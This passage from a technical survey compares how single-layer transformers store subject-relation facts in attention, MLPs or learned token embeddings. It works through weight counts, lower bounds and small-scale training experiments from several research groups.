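where the sum runs over all stored pairs (s′, r′), e_a(s′,r′) is the embedding of the answer to that pair, and the dot products are between the shortened vectors. Each stored answer therefore appears in proportion to how well its subject matches, multiplied by how well its relation matches.

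The multiplication is what attention alone lacked. Suppose d is 1,000, so that each half has 500 dimensions, and let a perfect match count as 1. Two unrelated subjects, or two unrelated relations, then match at around 1/√500, or 0.045. If both powers are 3, this falls to about 0.00009. For a prompt with "France" and "capital", the stored facts contribute as follows:

| Stored fact | Subject match | Relation match | Weight of the answer |
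|---|---|---|---|
| (France, capital) → Paris | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (France, currency) → euro | 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| (Japan, capital) → Tokyo | 0.00009 | 1 | 0.00009 |
| (Japan, currency) → yen | 0.00009 | 0.00009 | almost 0 |

In the attention-only construction, euro and Tokyo each scored half as much as Paris. In the MLP construction, matching only the subject or only the relation adds almost nothing to an answer's score. The proof uses higher powers when d is small compared with the number of subjects or relations.

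This MLP handles the Mozart example correctly. The fact (Mozart, birthplace) → Salzburg matches the query on both subject and relation, while Vienna gets only weak contributions from Mozart's place of death and Schubert's birthplace, which each match on one. Nichani and colleagues state the disjointness assumption for the whole task, but they never use it in their proof for the MLP.

What the proof does need is enough hidden units for popular answers. Limited width again adds noise to the scores, and every stored fact contributes a small error in the direction of its own answer. If C facts share one answer, their errors all fall on that answer's score and add a variance of about C/m. The remaining facts add about SR/(md). Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the conditions are

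Hd_h ≥ S + R, m ≥ C and md ≥ SR,

where C is now the number of facts that share the most common answer. The dimension d itself only has to exceed some power of the logarithm of the vocabulary size and a small fixed power of S and R. It no longer has to be as large as D. With disjoint answer sets, C can't exceed S, since each subject has only one answer per relation. If relations share answers, C can be larger and the MLP may have to be wider.

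The layer adds the MLP's output to the copied vectors, so "France" and "capital" are also candidates for the next token. The proof multiplies the MLP's second matrix by a large constant, which makes the answer score higher than either of them.

The proof also assumes that attention copies the two tokens exactly, which requires an unlimited β. Garcia and colleagues studied what happens when the copy is imperfect. They used a simpler task in which a single token, surrounded by filler tokens, stands for both the subject and the relation. They trained an attention layer and froze it, then inserted frozen MLPs of different widths that they had trained separately on the facts.

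An MLP stored all the facts as soon as its smallest margin rose above zero, but the whole transformer became accurate only when that margin was well above zero. The error in the copied vector also grew with the number of filler tokens, as the softmax calculation would suggest. With β = 10, France gets 99.2 per cent of the attention in a prompt of 32 tokens, but only 68 per cent among 10,000 noise tokens.

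An MLP inside a transformer therefore needs some spare capacity. Garcia and colleagues prove that if the error stays below a certain bound, the number of MLP weights still grows as N log N for N facts, as it does for an MLP on its own.

### What each construction costs

Multiplying the conditions gives the number of weights. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the attention-only construction needs

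(S + R) × max(R, D)

attention weights. The MLP construction needs SR weights in the MLP and (S + R) × d in attention.

Suppose there are 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and up to 500 answers per relation. The attention-only construction needs 1,010 × 500 = 505,000 attention weights to store the 10,000 facts, or about 50 per fact. The MLP construction needs only 10,000 MLP weights, or one per fact.

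The MLP construction also needs attention to filter and copy, which takes 1,010 weights per embedding dimension, so its overall saving is smaller than this 50-fold difference. If the embedding dimension d is 100, the attention has 101,000 weights, ten times as many as the MLP, and the attention-only construction has less than five times as many weights as the whole MLP construction. If d is 500, the MLP construction needs the same 505,000 attention weights as the attention-only construction, plus the MLP. It therefore saves weights only because an MLP allows a smaller d.

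The attention-only construction does much better with many relations that each have few answers:

| | S = 1,000, R = 10, D = 500 | S = 1,000, R = 100, D = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Attention-only: attention weights | 505,000 | 110,000 |
| MLP construction: MLP weights | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| MLP construction: attention weights if d = 100 | 101,000 | 110,000 |

With 100 relations and 50 answers each, attention needs about one weight per fact, just as the MLP does. Attention weights can replace MLP weights at close to one to one only if R is at least D and there are at least as many subjects as relations. In this case, at d = 100, the MLP construction needs more weights in total, because it needs the same amount of attention plus an MLP.

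Much of what people ask language models about is more like the first column. There are many people, places and companies, and a relation such as "birthplace" or "founder" has thousands of possible answers. If D doubles, the requirement for the attention-only construction doubles too, while the MLP requirement of SR stays the same. Real facts do not fill a complete grid, though, since people have no currency and countries have no birthplace. Nichani and colleagues note that both constructions extend to this case, with the number of actual facts in place of SR.

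The logarithmic factors are too large to treat these figures as real model sizes. At d = 500, a relation's sum of 500 answers and a subject's sum of ten would produce cross-talk of around √(510/500), or about 1, which is as large as the margin. If the errors follow a bell curve, d would have to be about 25,000 to recall all 10,000 facts correctly, even without the cross-talk between tokens in the same head. The theorem requires a much larger d, exceeding D by a factor of the sixth power of a logarithm, and the sixth power of log 10,000 alone is about 600,000.

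The MLP figure is just as optimistic. When Garcia and colleagues placed different MLPs in a transformer, the design from Nichani and colleagues needed 15 to 63 times more weights than their own best formula for the same number of facts. That formula needed up to three times more weights than MLPs trained by gradient descent. The size comparison is therefore useful mainly for showing how each construction's size grows with S, R and D.

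### The least that any model needs

Both theorems give sizes that are sufficient. Neither shows that a smaller model would fail. For that, Nichani and colleagues prove a separate lower bound, which applies to any model regardless of where it stores the facts. If the answers are random, a model that makes no errors needs at least

SR log D + (1 − c) RD log(V/D)

bits, where V is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term is the information needed to say which of D answers is right for each of the SR pairs. The second is the information needed to say which tokens are possible answers to each relation in the first place. The full bound requires many more subjects than answers per relation, but the first term is just the earlier counting bound for SR facts with D possible answers each.

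With 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and 500 answers per relation, the first term is about 90,000 bits. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the MLP construction has 10,000 weights, and each would have to hold about nine bits, which leaves little spare capacity. Each of the 505,000 weights in the attention-only construction would need to hold less than a fifth of a bit.

Most of this waste comes from the long sums of answers. The value-output matrices use 505,000 weights to store 15,000 links, 10,000 from subjects to answers and 5,000 from relations to answers. Only the ten relation tokens need sums of up to 500 answers, but those sums determine d for all 1,010 tokens. The figure of 505,000 applies only to this construction. A better design might avoid the waste, and there is no theorem that attention must be this inefficient.

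The requirement that attention grow with S + R may also be avoidable. With random embeddings, France and Japan share no feature that marks them as subjects, so the heads have to encode every subject separately. If a model could learn its embeddings, all subjects could share a component in one direction, which a single head could use to detect any of them. The lower bound assumes that subjects and relations have already been distinguished from noise, so it does not include the capacity needed to do this.

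The theorems also cover only the two extremes, where either attention or the MLP stores every fact. The evidence that one layer can divide the facts between attention and the MLP comes from the small transformers that Nichani and colleagues trained on this task.

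## Storing the facts in the token embeddings instead

Nichani and colleagues assume random, fixed embeddings, so in their task the model can store facts only in the value-output matrices or the MLP. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Shauli Ravfogel, Gilad Yehudai, Joan Bruna and Alberto Bietti let the model learn its embeddings too, and prove that one layer can then recall every fact even though neither its attention nor its MLP stores any.

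Their task has N subjects and R relations. Each relation pairs every subject with a different answer, and all relations share the same N answers, so the task includes cases like Mozart's birthplace and place of death, which the attention-only construction of Nichani and colleagues cannot handle. The task is easier in one respect, because the prompt contains only the subject and the relation, with no noise tokens to filter out, so attention can average the two.

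### A subject vector made of answers

Every answer gets a code, a list of 6 log₂ N entries that are each 1 or −1. With 4,096 answers, log₂ N is 12 and a code has 72 entries. The dot product of a code with itself is 72, and the proof shows that codes can be chosen so that the dot product of any two different ones is at most 54. The right answer therefore scores at least 18 higher than any other.

A subject's embedding consists of the codes of its R answers, one after another, followed by a 0. A relation's embedding is zero everywhere except in the last entry, which is the number of the relation. This takes d = 6R log₂ N + 1 dimensions. With codes of only two entries, an example would be:

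- Salzburg = (1, −1) and Vienna = (−1, 1)
- Mozart = (1, −1, −1, 1, 0), with his birthplace first and his place of death second
- birthplace = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and place of death = (0, 0, 0, 0, 2)

For "Mozart" and "place of death", the attention layer adds the two vectors and passes (1, −1, −1, 1, 2) to the MLP. The MLP gives each block a penalty p, which is twice the difference between the block's number and the relation's number. Here that is 2 for the Salzburg block and 0 for the Vienna block. For each entry c of a block, the MLP then computes

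ReLU(c − p) − ReLU(−c − p).

If p is 0, this equals c. If p is 2 or more, both terms are 0, because c is never larger than 1 or smaller than −1. Adding up the blocks leaves (−1, 1), the code for Vienna.

The MLP's weights depend on how the relations are numbered but not on any city. If Mozart had died in Salzburg, only his embedding would be different. A person born in Vienna who died in Salzburg doesn't cause a tie either, because that person's embedding has the same two codes as Mozart's in the opposite order. The relation now determines which part of the subject's vector gets through, instead of adding its own votes for answers.

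Attention can do this selection without an MLP. The second version of the theorem has R heads, one for each relation, and the value matrix of head j copies only block j of the subject's embedding. The query-key matrices make this head attend to the subject if the prompt contains relation j. Otherwise the head attends to the relation token, where the block it copies is empty. Each head needs 6 log₂ N dimensions, and d rises slightly to 6R log₂ N + 6 log₂ R + 1 because the relations now need codes too. With 16 relations and 4,096 subjects, there are 16 heads of 72 dimensions each. A deeper variant uses two heads per layer. Each layer after the first erases half of the remaining blocks, so 16 relations take five layers.

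A head in this model writes "Vienna" into the output without storing anything about Mozart, so finding the head that produces an answer does not show that its value-output matrix holds the fact.

### The facts still take up space

An embedding dimension that grows only with log N does not beat the lower bound from counting, because there are N embeddings. Together they contain about 6NR log₂ N one-bit entries, roughly six times the NR log₂ N bits that the facts require. The earlier bound left out the embeddings, but their bits count here because the facts are stored in them. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their total number of parameters is similar to that of the earlier constructions.

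This construction mainly saves computation. To process a token, a model reads one row of its embedding table, whereas it multiplies by every weight of an ordinary MLP. The width of the construction's MLP only has to grow with R log N, so doubling the number of subjects mostly adds rows that the model rarely reads. The saving depends on there being few relations, because the length of each row grows in proportion to R. If no two facts have the same answer, the rows don't need to grow this quickly, because the facts can be stored in the embeddings of the answers, with 6 log₂(NR) dimensions.

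Chained questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" require a larger model. To answer k steps at once, the constructions need either an MLP with about NR hidden units or embeddings with about Rᵏ log N dimensions. If the model writes out each intermediate answer, one layer with about R log N + k dimensions is enough, because it can look up the embedding of each new subject.

### Learned and frozen embeddings compared

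To see whether training finds such a solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations and d from 32 to 768. Attention averaged the tokens, and the MLP had 4d hidden units. In a control experiment, they froze the subjects' input embeddings at their random starting values and trained everything else.

With learned embeddings, d = 128 was enough for perfect recall at every number of relations tested, but with frozen embeddings, 16 relations required d = 512. At d = 128, the model with frozen embeddings recalled only 7 per cent of the facts for 16 relations, although its MLP was the same size as in the model with learned embeddings.

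The encoding in the theorem's proof would use 1,153 dimensions here, with 72 numbers per answer in each subject's embedding. Training produced a much more compact encoding, with 8 numbers per answer. This is still consistent with the counting bound. Sixteen random pairings of 4,096 subjects with 4,096 answers contain about 692,000 bits, and the subject embeddings contain 524,288 numbers, so about 1.3 bits per number would be enough.

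They also varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations, and searched for the smallest d that gave 95 per cent accuracy. With learned embeddings, the required d rose by a roughly constant amount each time N doubled, as the theorem predicts. With frozen embeddings, it grew in proportion to N when the MLP's width was fixed at 64, and to about √N when the width was 4d. Both frozen results are expected if the MLP holds the facts, because its number of weights is proportional to d at fixed width and to d² at width 4d.

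This control is less strict than the setting of Nichani and colleagues, who also fix the output vectors. The output embeddings remained trainable, so a model with frozen input embeddings could have stored some facts in them. The experiment shows clearly that the input embeddings matter, but it can't show how much the attention and MLP weights could store by themselves.

### New facts for an old MLP

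Recall might be better with learned embeddings because they contain the answers, or only because the MLP can tell them apart more easily. To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map for each relation, from a subject's embedding to the vector of its answer, and tried it on held-out subjects. In models with enough capacity, these maps recovered nearly every answer. A map fitted on some subjects can work for others only if all their embeddings encode the relation, such as birthplace, in the same way. With frozen embeddings, the maps did no better than chance, because random vectors contain no information about the answers.

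They then used the maps to calculate the smallest change to the vector that would replace one subject's answer for one relation with another, and ran the rest of the model on the changed vector. The output mostly switched to the new answer for that relation and stayed the same for the others.

The strongest evidence comes from a transfer test. After training, they froze the whole model except for the subject embeddings and drew a new set of random facts. They then used the linear maps to calculate each subject's new embedding, without training, as the shortest vector from which the maps would return all of its new answers. The frozen MLP got a substantial share of the new facts right, though it should have scored at chance if it had stored the old ones. When they repeated the test on models trained with frozen embeddings, accuracy was close to chance.

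The MLP had evidently learned mostly a general procedure for selecting an answer. The test shows that training put most of the facts in the token embeddings. It doesn't rule out that the MLP stores some too, since a model could combine a general selector with corrections for particular subjects.

### The right subject and the wrong relation

If d is too small, the answers inside a subject's embedding must share dimensions, and the selector should return a mixture of them. Most errors should be answers to a different question about the same subject, such as Vienna for Mozart's birthplace. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this prediction on 16 relations, using models too small to recall every fact. Each pair of rows in the table compares models of similar accuracy.

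| Subject embeddings | d | Accuracy | Errors that give the subject's answer to another relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

At d = 48, the model with learned embeddings gave on average 36 per cent of its probability to the right answer and 34 per cent to the subject's 15 other answers. A wrong answer picked at random would be one of those 15 only 0.37 per cent of the time. When the model was wrong, the right answer typically still ranked third out of 4,096.

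The frozen models also made many errors of this kind, so the pattern isn't unique to storage in embeddings, though it is much weaker in the frozen models. The pattern differs from the early training stage that Nichani and colleagues describe, in which the model's output depends on the relation but not on the subject.

The errors in this experiment are a poor match for the language-model hallucinations that Ravfogel and colleagues compare them to, such as naming the wrong capital city. Giving another country's capital confuses one subject with another, but only about 3 per cent of the errors were answers that belonged to one of the ten most similar subjects. The experiment also makes it unusually easy to confuse relations, because every relation has the same possible answers. A model that has learned that birthplaces are cities could rule out "composer" as Mozart's birthplace, even if his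 vector contains both his birthplace and his occupation.

### Whether training generally prefers the embeddings

Other researchers have studied how models store the links of a graph, where each link between two nodes is a small fact. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found that training arranged the node embeddings according to the shape of the whole graph. Nodes on the same path ended up with similar embeddings even if they had never appeared together in training.

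When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings of small models, the same architecture learned the same links in its single trainable middle layer, so the models could have stored them there instead. In wide models on tiny graphs, this kind of lookup formed within two steps of gradient descent, while the arrangement of the embeddings took about 100. The arrangement did not save much space either, since a lookup needed at most twice as many bits on sparse graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues partly explain why a model with only an embedding layer and an output layer ends up with the slower solution, but the question is still open for deeper models.

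Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, show that near-perfect recall doesn't always produce this arrangement. They trained transformers on graphs of 60 nodes until more than 99.9 per cent of predictions were correct, then compared the graph distances between nodes with the distances between their vectors in the final layer. The rank correlation was about 0.04 for chains and cycles, and 0.63 for a less regular graph with some long-range links.

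This result is less of a problem for storage in embeddings than it seems, because "geometric" has two meanings here. In the graph studies, it means that nodes close together in the graph have nearby vectors, while Ravfogel and colleagues use it to mean that a linear map can read a subject's answers from its vector. A node's vector could contain the code of the next node without being near the next node's own vector. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed models in which the vectors of linked nodes were far apart and those of nodes two links apart were close together, a regular pattern that a simple comparison of distances would miss.

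### Whether a layer in a large model could do the same

Nichani and colleagues fixed the embeddings because they regard them as "global quantities in a larger network", in which the associative memory performs only one subtask, so the embeddings can't be optimized for that subtask alone. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) adds that fixed embeddings isolate storage and retrieval from the rest of the architecture, which is useful for studying what a single matrix can do.

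The objection has some merit for the experiments with random facts, where a subject's input embedding only has to help recall that subject's answers. In a language model, the embedding of "Paris" also has to help with grammar and with other uses of the name, such as Paris Hilton and the Paris of Greek myth. Most names consist of several tokens, so they have no embedding of their own. Nichani and colleagues asked whether well-chosen embeddings would allow more efficient constructions. The later theorem answers that question for a single layer, but not for a layer that shares its input with many others.

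In a slightly more realistic experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 template sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with a separate token for each word. The model learned to complete 99.4 per cent of a sample. Linear maps recovered 71 per cent of answers from the input embeddings of the subject's words, and 52 per cent from the layer's output vectors. Learned embeddings can evidently hold answers even when names have several tokens and the model also has to predict the other words. But the percentages probably overstate how many individual facts the embeddings hold, because some answers, such as a person's gender, are easy to guess from a name.

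For large models, the usual reply is that the useful vector doesn't have to be the token embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that earlier layers could build a vector containing a subject's answers, so that a later layer would only have to select among them. In line with this, their probes of pretrained models showed that answers are easier to read from later layers than from the input. Noroozizadeh and colleagues likewise count an arrangement as geometric storage even if it first appears in a later layer.

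This reply keeps the claim that an MLP selects the answer but drops the claim that the embedding table stores the facts. If the vector for "Mozart" contains Salzburg only after several layers, and the token embeddings didn't supply it, then attention or MLP weights in those layers must have, and the counting bound applies to those weights in full. The later MLP that selects the answer would then hold few facts, but an earlier MLP might hold many. Storage in embeddings therefore models how a transformer might use a fact after retrieving it, but doesn't show which layers retrieved the fact when a name has several tokens.

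Some architectures from 2026 avoid the problem by giving inner layers their own lookup tables. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a module called Engram, which uses the last few tokens to look up trained vectors, so a name of several tokens can have its own entries. A gate compares the retrieved vectors with the current context and reduces their contribution if the two don't match. Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers use up several early layers of attention and MLPs to put such names together.

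They also tested how much of a model should consist of such tables. Their models contain MLPs called experts, only a few of which are active for any one token. With total parameters and computation fixed, predictions were best when about 20 to 25 per cent of the inactive parameters went to the lookup tables and the rest to experts. This is evidence that lookup vectors are a good use of parameters in a large model, but only indirect evidence about facts, since the tables also store common phrases. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram gained 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5.0 points on BBH, a test of reasoning.

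Some models already use this design. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in two of its blocks, and *NGM* (2026) describes a similar gated lookup in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

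## Small transformers trained on random facts: how capacity depends on attention and MLP size

The constructions show that a single layer could store its facts in either attention or the MLP, but not how a trained layer would use the two. Nichani and colleagues therefore trained one-layer transformers of many sizes on their recall task and measured how many facts each could learn.

### Varying the shape of the model

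They described a model's shape by its number of heads and two ratios. The first ratio, α = Hd_h/d, is the combined internal size of the heads divided by the embedding dimension. The second, β = m/d, is the width of the MLP divided by the embedding dimension. The model has 4αd² attention weights and 2βd² MLP weights. A standard transformer has α = 1 and β = 4, which puts a third of these weights in attention. Setting α = 2 and β = 2 keeps the total the same but puts two thirds of the weights in attention.

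For each model size, Nichani and colleagues searched for the largest set of random facts that the model could learn with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Each set had as many subjects as relations, and each relation had eight possible answers, so a model that had learned only which answers were possible for each relation would get one prompt in eight right. The prompts had 32 tokens, and training ran for 16,384 steps with 1,024 new prompts per step. The researchers tried three learning rates and kept the best result.

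The number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its total number of weights, for a wide range of model shapes. The trend was the same with 4 or 16 attention heads, with as many answers per relation as subjects, and with far more subjects than relations.

For any one model shape, this result is weak evidence of where the facts are stored, because attention weights, MLP weights and their total all grow as d². The number of facts would therefore grow in proportion to the total even if only one part stored them. In a more informative second experiment, Nichani and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,024 facts, with 32 subjects and 32 relations, and measured accuracy for different sizes of attention and MLP. A model with a smaller MLP could still reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy if it had more attention weights, and vice versa.

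This exchange had a limit, because a larger MLP could not make up for very little attention. Nichani and colleagues connect the limit to filtering, which only attention can do. Their theorems require a combined head size of at least S + R for filtering, and S + R is 64 here.

### Which part holds the 1,024 facts

Nichani and colleagues see these results as evidence that a model can store facts in attention and the MLP at the same time. That is plausible, but accuracy alone can't show how a particular model divides the facts between the two.

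However, the two constructions need almost the same amount of attention for this dataset. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the attention-only construction needs heads with a combined size of 64 and an embedding dimension of 32. Any model with at least 32 embedding dimensions that can filter the prompt therefore has about enough attention to store all 1,024 facts as well. If its MLP is also large, it could store the facts in attention, store them in the MLP, or split them between the two, and reach the same accuracy.

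Models with very small MLPs are easier to interpret. Choosing one of eight answers takes three bits, so the 1,024 answers contain 3,072 bits. If the embeddings are fixed and the MLP has too few weights to store all those bits, attention must store the rest. The same argument doesn't work for models with very small attention layers, because attention always has to be large enough to filter.

In between, extra attention might reduce the MLP weights a model needs without storing any facts itself. Garcia and colleagues showed that an MLP needs a larger margin, and therefore more weights, when the input it gets from attention is noisy. More attention weights could allow a cleaner copy of "France" and "capital", so a smaller MLP would be enough. This could explain part of the trade-off in the heat map.

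The dataset also favours attention. With 32 relations and only eight possible answers each, the attention-only construction needs about two weights per fact, compared with 50 in the earlier example of ten relations with 500 answers each. If trained models also need more weights per fact when relations have many possible answers, attention would be a much poorer substitute for an MLP on facts such as birthplaces.

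### Attention and MLP at equal parameter counts

Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, directly compared storage in attention and MLP layers. They took all 2,500 ordered pairs from a vocabulary of 50 tokens, with no noise tokens, and assigned each pair a random next token. Treating the first token as the subject and the second as the relation gives 2,500 facts, with the same 50 possible answers for every relation.

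They first proved that one attention layer can memorise at least Hd_h + d such pairs without an MLP. Their proof uses linear independence instead of the earlier construction's vote counting. The query comes from the second token and the keys come from both, so the share of attention that each token receives depends on the pair. Suitable query-key matrices make the heads' combined outputs for all these pairs linearly independent. The output matrices can then map each one to any answer, because a system of independent linear equations always has a solution.

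This construction avoids the tie between Salzburg and Vienna because "Mozart" no longer adds the same vector to every prompt. The query-key matrices now help determine the answer, whereas in the earlier constructions they only filtered the prompt. However, the construction needs many attention weights, about 4d for each additional pair, or 40 if d is 10. The models that Dana and colleagues trained did better than this guarantee, and their accuracy rose linearly with the number of heads.

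For comparison, Dana and colleagues trained a second model with a single head and an MLP, which they widened until both models had the same number of parameters. Its accuracy did not grow linearly. They explain that MLPs are harder to optimise, and that the MLP had not reached its full potential by the time the attention-only model had finished learning. They saw the same problem with a larger vocabulary and embedding dimension, and with five layers instead of one.

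At first sight, these results conflict with the heat map, where MLP weights were a good substitute for attention weights. But the two experiments differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Nichani and colleagues | Dana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 32 tokens, mostly noise | 2 tokens |
| Embedding dimension as models grow | grows | stays fixed |
| Attention in models with an MLP | varies | one head |
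| Measure of capacity | most facts learned at 99% accuracy | accuracy on 2,500 facts |
| Training steps | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Learning rate | best of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 | falls from 0.1 to 0.05 |

The fixed embedding dimension probably matters most. With d = 10, the value in many of their experiments, a head has 400 weights and 20 heads have 8,000. A one-head model with the same total number of weights has an MLP with 380 hidden units, which is 38 times the embedding dimension instead of the usual four. All 2,500 pairs reach this MLP as vectors of only ten numbers, so many are hard to tell apart. In the attention-only model, by contrast, each extra head adds a new mixture of the two tokens. When d grows with the model, as in the scaling experiments of Nichani and colleagues, the MLP's inputs become easier to separate.

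Measuring capacity by accuracy on a fixed set of facts is also a problem, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent and the curve has to flatten as a model approaches that level. A flattening curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model stores facts poorly.

Dana and colleagues' explanation, slow optimisation, is reasonable but hard to judge without longer training runs. Their learning rate was also at least five times the highest that Nichani and colleagues tried, and a rate that suits attention may not suit a wide MLP. Dana and colleagues conclude that MLPs have the greater capacity, and suggest that this could explain why large language models, which train for much longer, store facts in MLPs. Their experiment mainly shows that attention can be the easier place to store facts when training is short.

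### How training and embeddings change the result

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) show how much these measurements depend on the training procedure in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They trained one-layer, single-head transformers with standard proportions and learned embeddings, and searched automatically for good training settings. Each model trained on all the facts at every step, for up to 40,000 steps. They then looked for the smallest embedding dimension at which a model recalled all N facts.

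This dimension, d, grew only logarithmically as the number of facts, N, increased from 45 to 49,920. A statistical test rejected the other formulas considered, including a power law. The models had about 12d² attention and MLP weights, so their number grew only as (log N)².

So few weights can't hold N random facts when N is large. Most of the facts must therefore be in the embedding table, as in the models Ravfogel and colleagues trained with learned embeddings. The result is thus consistent with the linear growth Nichani and colleagues found with fixed embeddings.

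Basareh and colleagues also kept d at 8 and added layers. Each layer added the same number of attention and MLP weights, but the number of facts learned grew more slowly than the number of layers. They used a fixed training budget, so deeper models might have learned more with longer training. As with the wide MLP of Dana and colleagues, adding weights at a fixed embedding dimension helped less than the parameter count would suggest.

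### How gradient descent learns where to look

All these experiments measure the result of training but don't explain it. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) worked out how many weights gradient descent needs in a simplified version of the recall task. A single token stands for both the subject and the relation, and each of N tokens has its own answer. A prompt contains T random tokens, one of which carries a mark that attention can detect. The model must find the marked token and return its answer.

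They compared two models with random, fixed embeddings:

- The attention-only model stores the facts in a value matrix with d² weights.
- The model with an MLP has no separate value matrix. The first layer of its MLP is random and fixed, and the second layer, with md weights, stores the facts.

Training takes only three gradient steps. The first and third change the matrix that stores the facts, and the second changes the query-key matrix. Most of the analysis concerns the second step, because learning the answers is comparatively easy once attention can find the marked token.

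For n training prompts, and without constants and logarithmic factors, the attention-only model succeeds if

d² ≥ max(N, N^(2/3) T^(8/3) / n^(4/3)).

The first term is the familiar capacity limit of one weight per fact. The second comes from the difficulty of finding the marked token among the others. With 10,000 facts and 100,000 training prompts, the two terms are equal for prompts of 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, the second term rises to about 400,000, so the model needs 40 times as many weights for the same facts. Sixteen times as many training prompts would bring the requirement back to 10,000 weights.

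The model with an MLP needs md ≥ N, and it must also overcome several kinds of noise in the second step. In the range of sizes that Vural and colleagues tested, the main one comes from the MLP's random first layer, and the condition is

md ≥ N √m T² / n.

The query-key matrix learns from an error signal that the random hidden units distort as it passes back through them. For the same 10,000 facts and 100,000 training prompts, an MLP of width m = d² needs about 10,000 weights if prompts have 30 tokens, 32,000 if they have 100, and 32 million if they have 1,000. The attention-only model needs 10,000 in all three cases. The formula leaves out too much for these figures to be realistic sizes, but Vural and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the number of weights the MLP needs grows with the number of facts about as fast as the formula predicts.

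The MLP allows a much smaller embedding dimension for short prompts, about 22 instead of 100 in this example, but it makes it harder to learn which tokens to attend to when prompts are longer. The MLP therefore has no general advantage early in training, at least if its first layer is random and fixed.

Longer training reduces the penalty for long prompts. Vural and colleagues trained the attention-only model for 16 passes through the data with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. Even when the prompts had about as many tokens as the vocabulary, the number of weights the model needed was close to the capacity limit. They tested longer training only on the attention-only model, so the MLP's disadvantage might also shrink with more training.

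Each of their models has only one trainable place to store facts, so the formulas can predict which model will learn a task, but not where a model with both a trainable value matrix and a trainable MLP would store them.

### Why simple associations go into the MLP

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) study models in which attention and the MLP compete. They distinguish associations that depend only on the last token, such as "to" → "the", from predictions that combine several tokens in the prompt.

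Their main task contains both. In a sequence of characters, one character acts as a trigger. Half of the time, the next character is a "noise" character that is the same in all sequences. Otherwise, it is a target character that changes from one sequence to the next. The model can learn the link from trigger to noise once, but it has to look up the target in the current sequence.

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on this task, which learned to predict the noise character about half the time. When they removed the second MLP after training, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. The MLP had evidently learned the fixed association, while attention looked up the target.

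They explain this with a simplified layer in which a feed-forward matrix and an attention value matrix both start at zero and add their outputs. The feed-forward matrix receives the last token, which is always the trigger. Attention has not yet learned to favor any token, so the value matrix receives an average of all the tokens in the sequence. After one gradient step with equal learning rates, the feed-forward matrix raises the score of the noise character by about 0.5. The value matrix raises it by about 0.5/V, where V is the number of different characters. Their experiments use 65 characters, which makes this increase less than 0.01.

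The weak signal is also harder to distinguish from random variation between training sequences. The number of sequences needed grows only logarithmically with V for the feed-forward matrix, but in proportion to V for the value matrix. This is what Chen and colleagues mean when they attribute the division of labour to noise in the gradients.

Attention can still store the association in models without MLPs. In these models, Chen and colleagues found signs that a small part of a value matrix held the link to the noise character, and they could partly remove that part. In the full model, the MLP stores the association because it learns the link sooner than attention does.

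They also divided a fixed number of parameters between attention and MLPs in different proportions. Models with fewer MLP parameters were worse at predicting which character usually follows another. Attention and MLP parameters were therefore less interchangeable here than in the heat map for 1,024 facts, but these models trained for only 100 steps, so the difference may reflect learning speed more than storage capacity.

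### Whether the same applies to facts

The noise argument depends on the MLP having a clear view of the relevant token while attention does not. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the MLP is a single matrix W_F that reads the vector x directly, and that attention gives x a fixed share a of its weight before applying a value matrix W_V. Their combined output is

W_F x + a W_V x.

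The gradient for W_V is a times the gradient for W_F, and the output of W_V is also multiplied by a. If both matrices start at zero and have the same learning rate, attention therefore contributes a² times as much as the MLP throughout training. For a = 1/32, this is about 0.1 per cent. If attention is entirely on the right token, a is 1 and each matrix learns half of the association. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't by itself store more of the association in the MLP when both matrices receive the same input.

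In the recall task of Nichani and colleagues, the last token is always the same end token, and the MLP receives only the output of attention. Before attention learns to filter the prompt, the MLP also gets a diluted version of "France" and "capital". Chen and colleagues' argument therefore gives no reason to expect such a model to store its facts in the MLP. The value-output matrices might even start learning the facts earlier, because the MLP depends on their output.

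Chen and colleagues class factual recall with the predictions that combine several tokens, since a model needs both the subject and the relation. In one of their examples, the pretrained model Pythia-1B completes "Madrid is located in" with "the" 50 per cent of the time and with "Spain" 8 per cent of the time. When they replaced one MLP matrix in the last layer with an approximation that kept only about 1 per cent of its rank, the probability of "the" fell to 3 per cent and that of "Spain" rose to 30 per cent. Most of that matrix was evidently more useful for predicting a common word than for recalling the fact, but the result does not show whether the same is true of MLPs in earlier layers.

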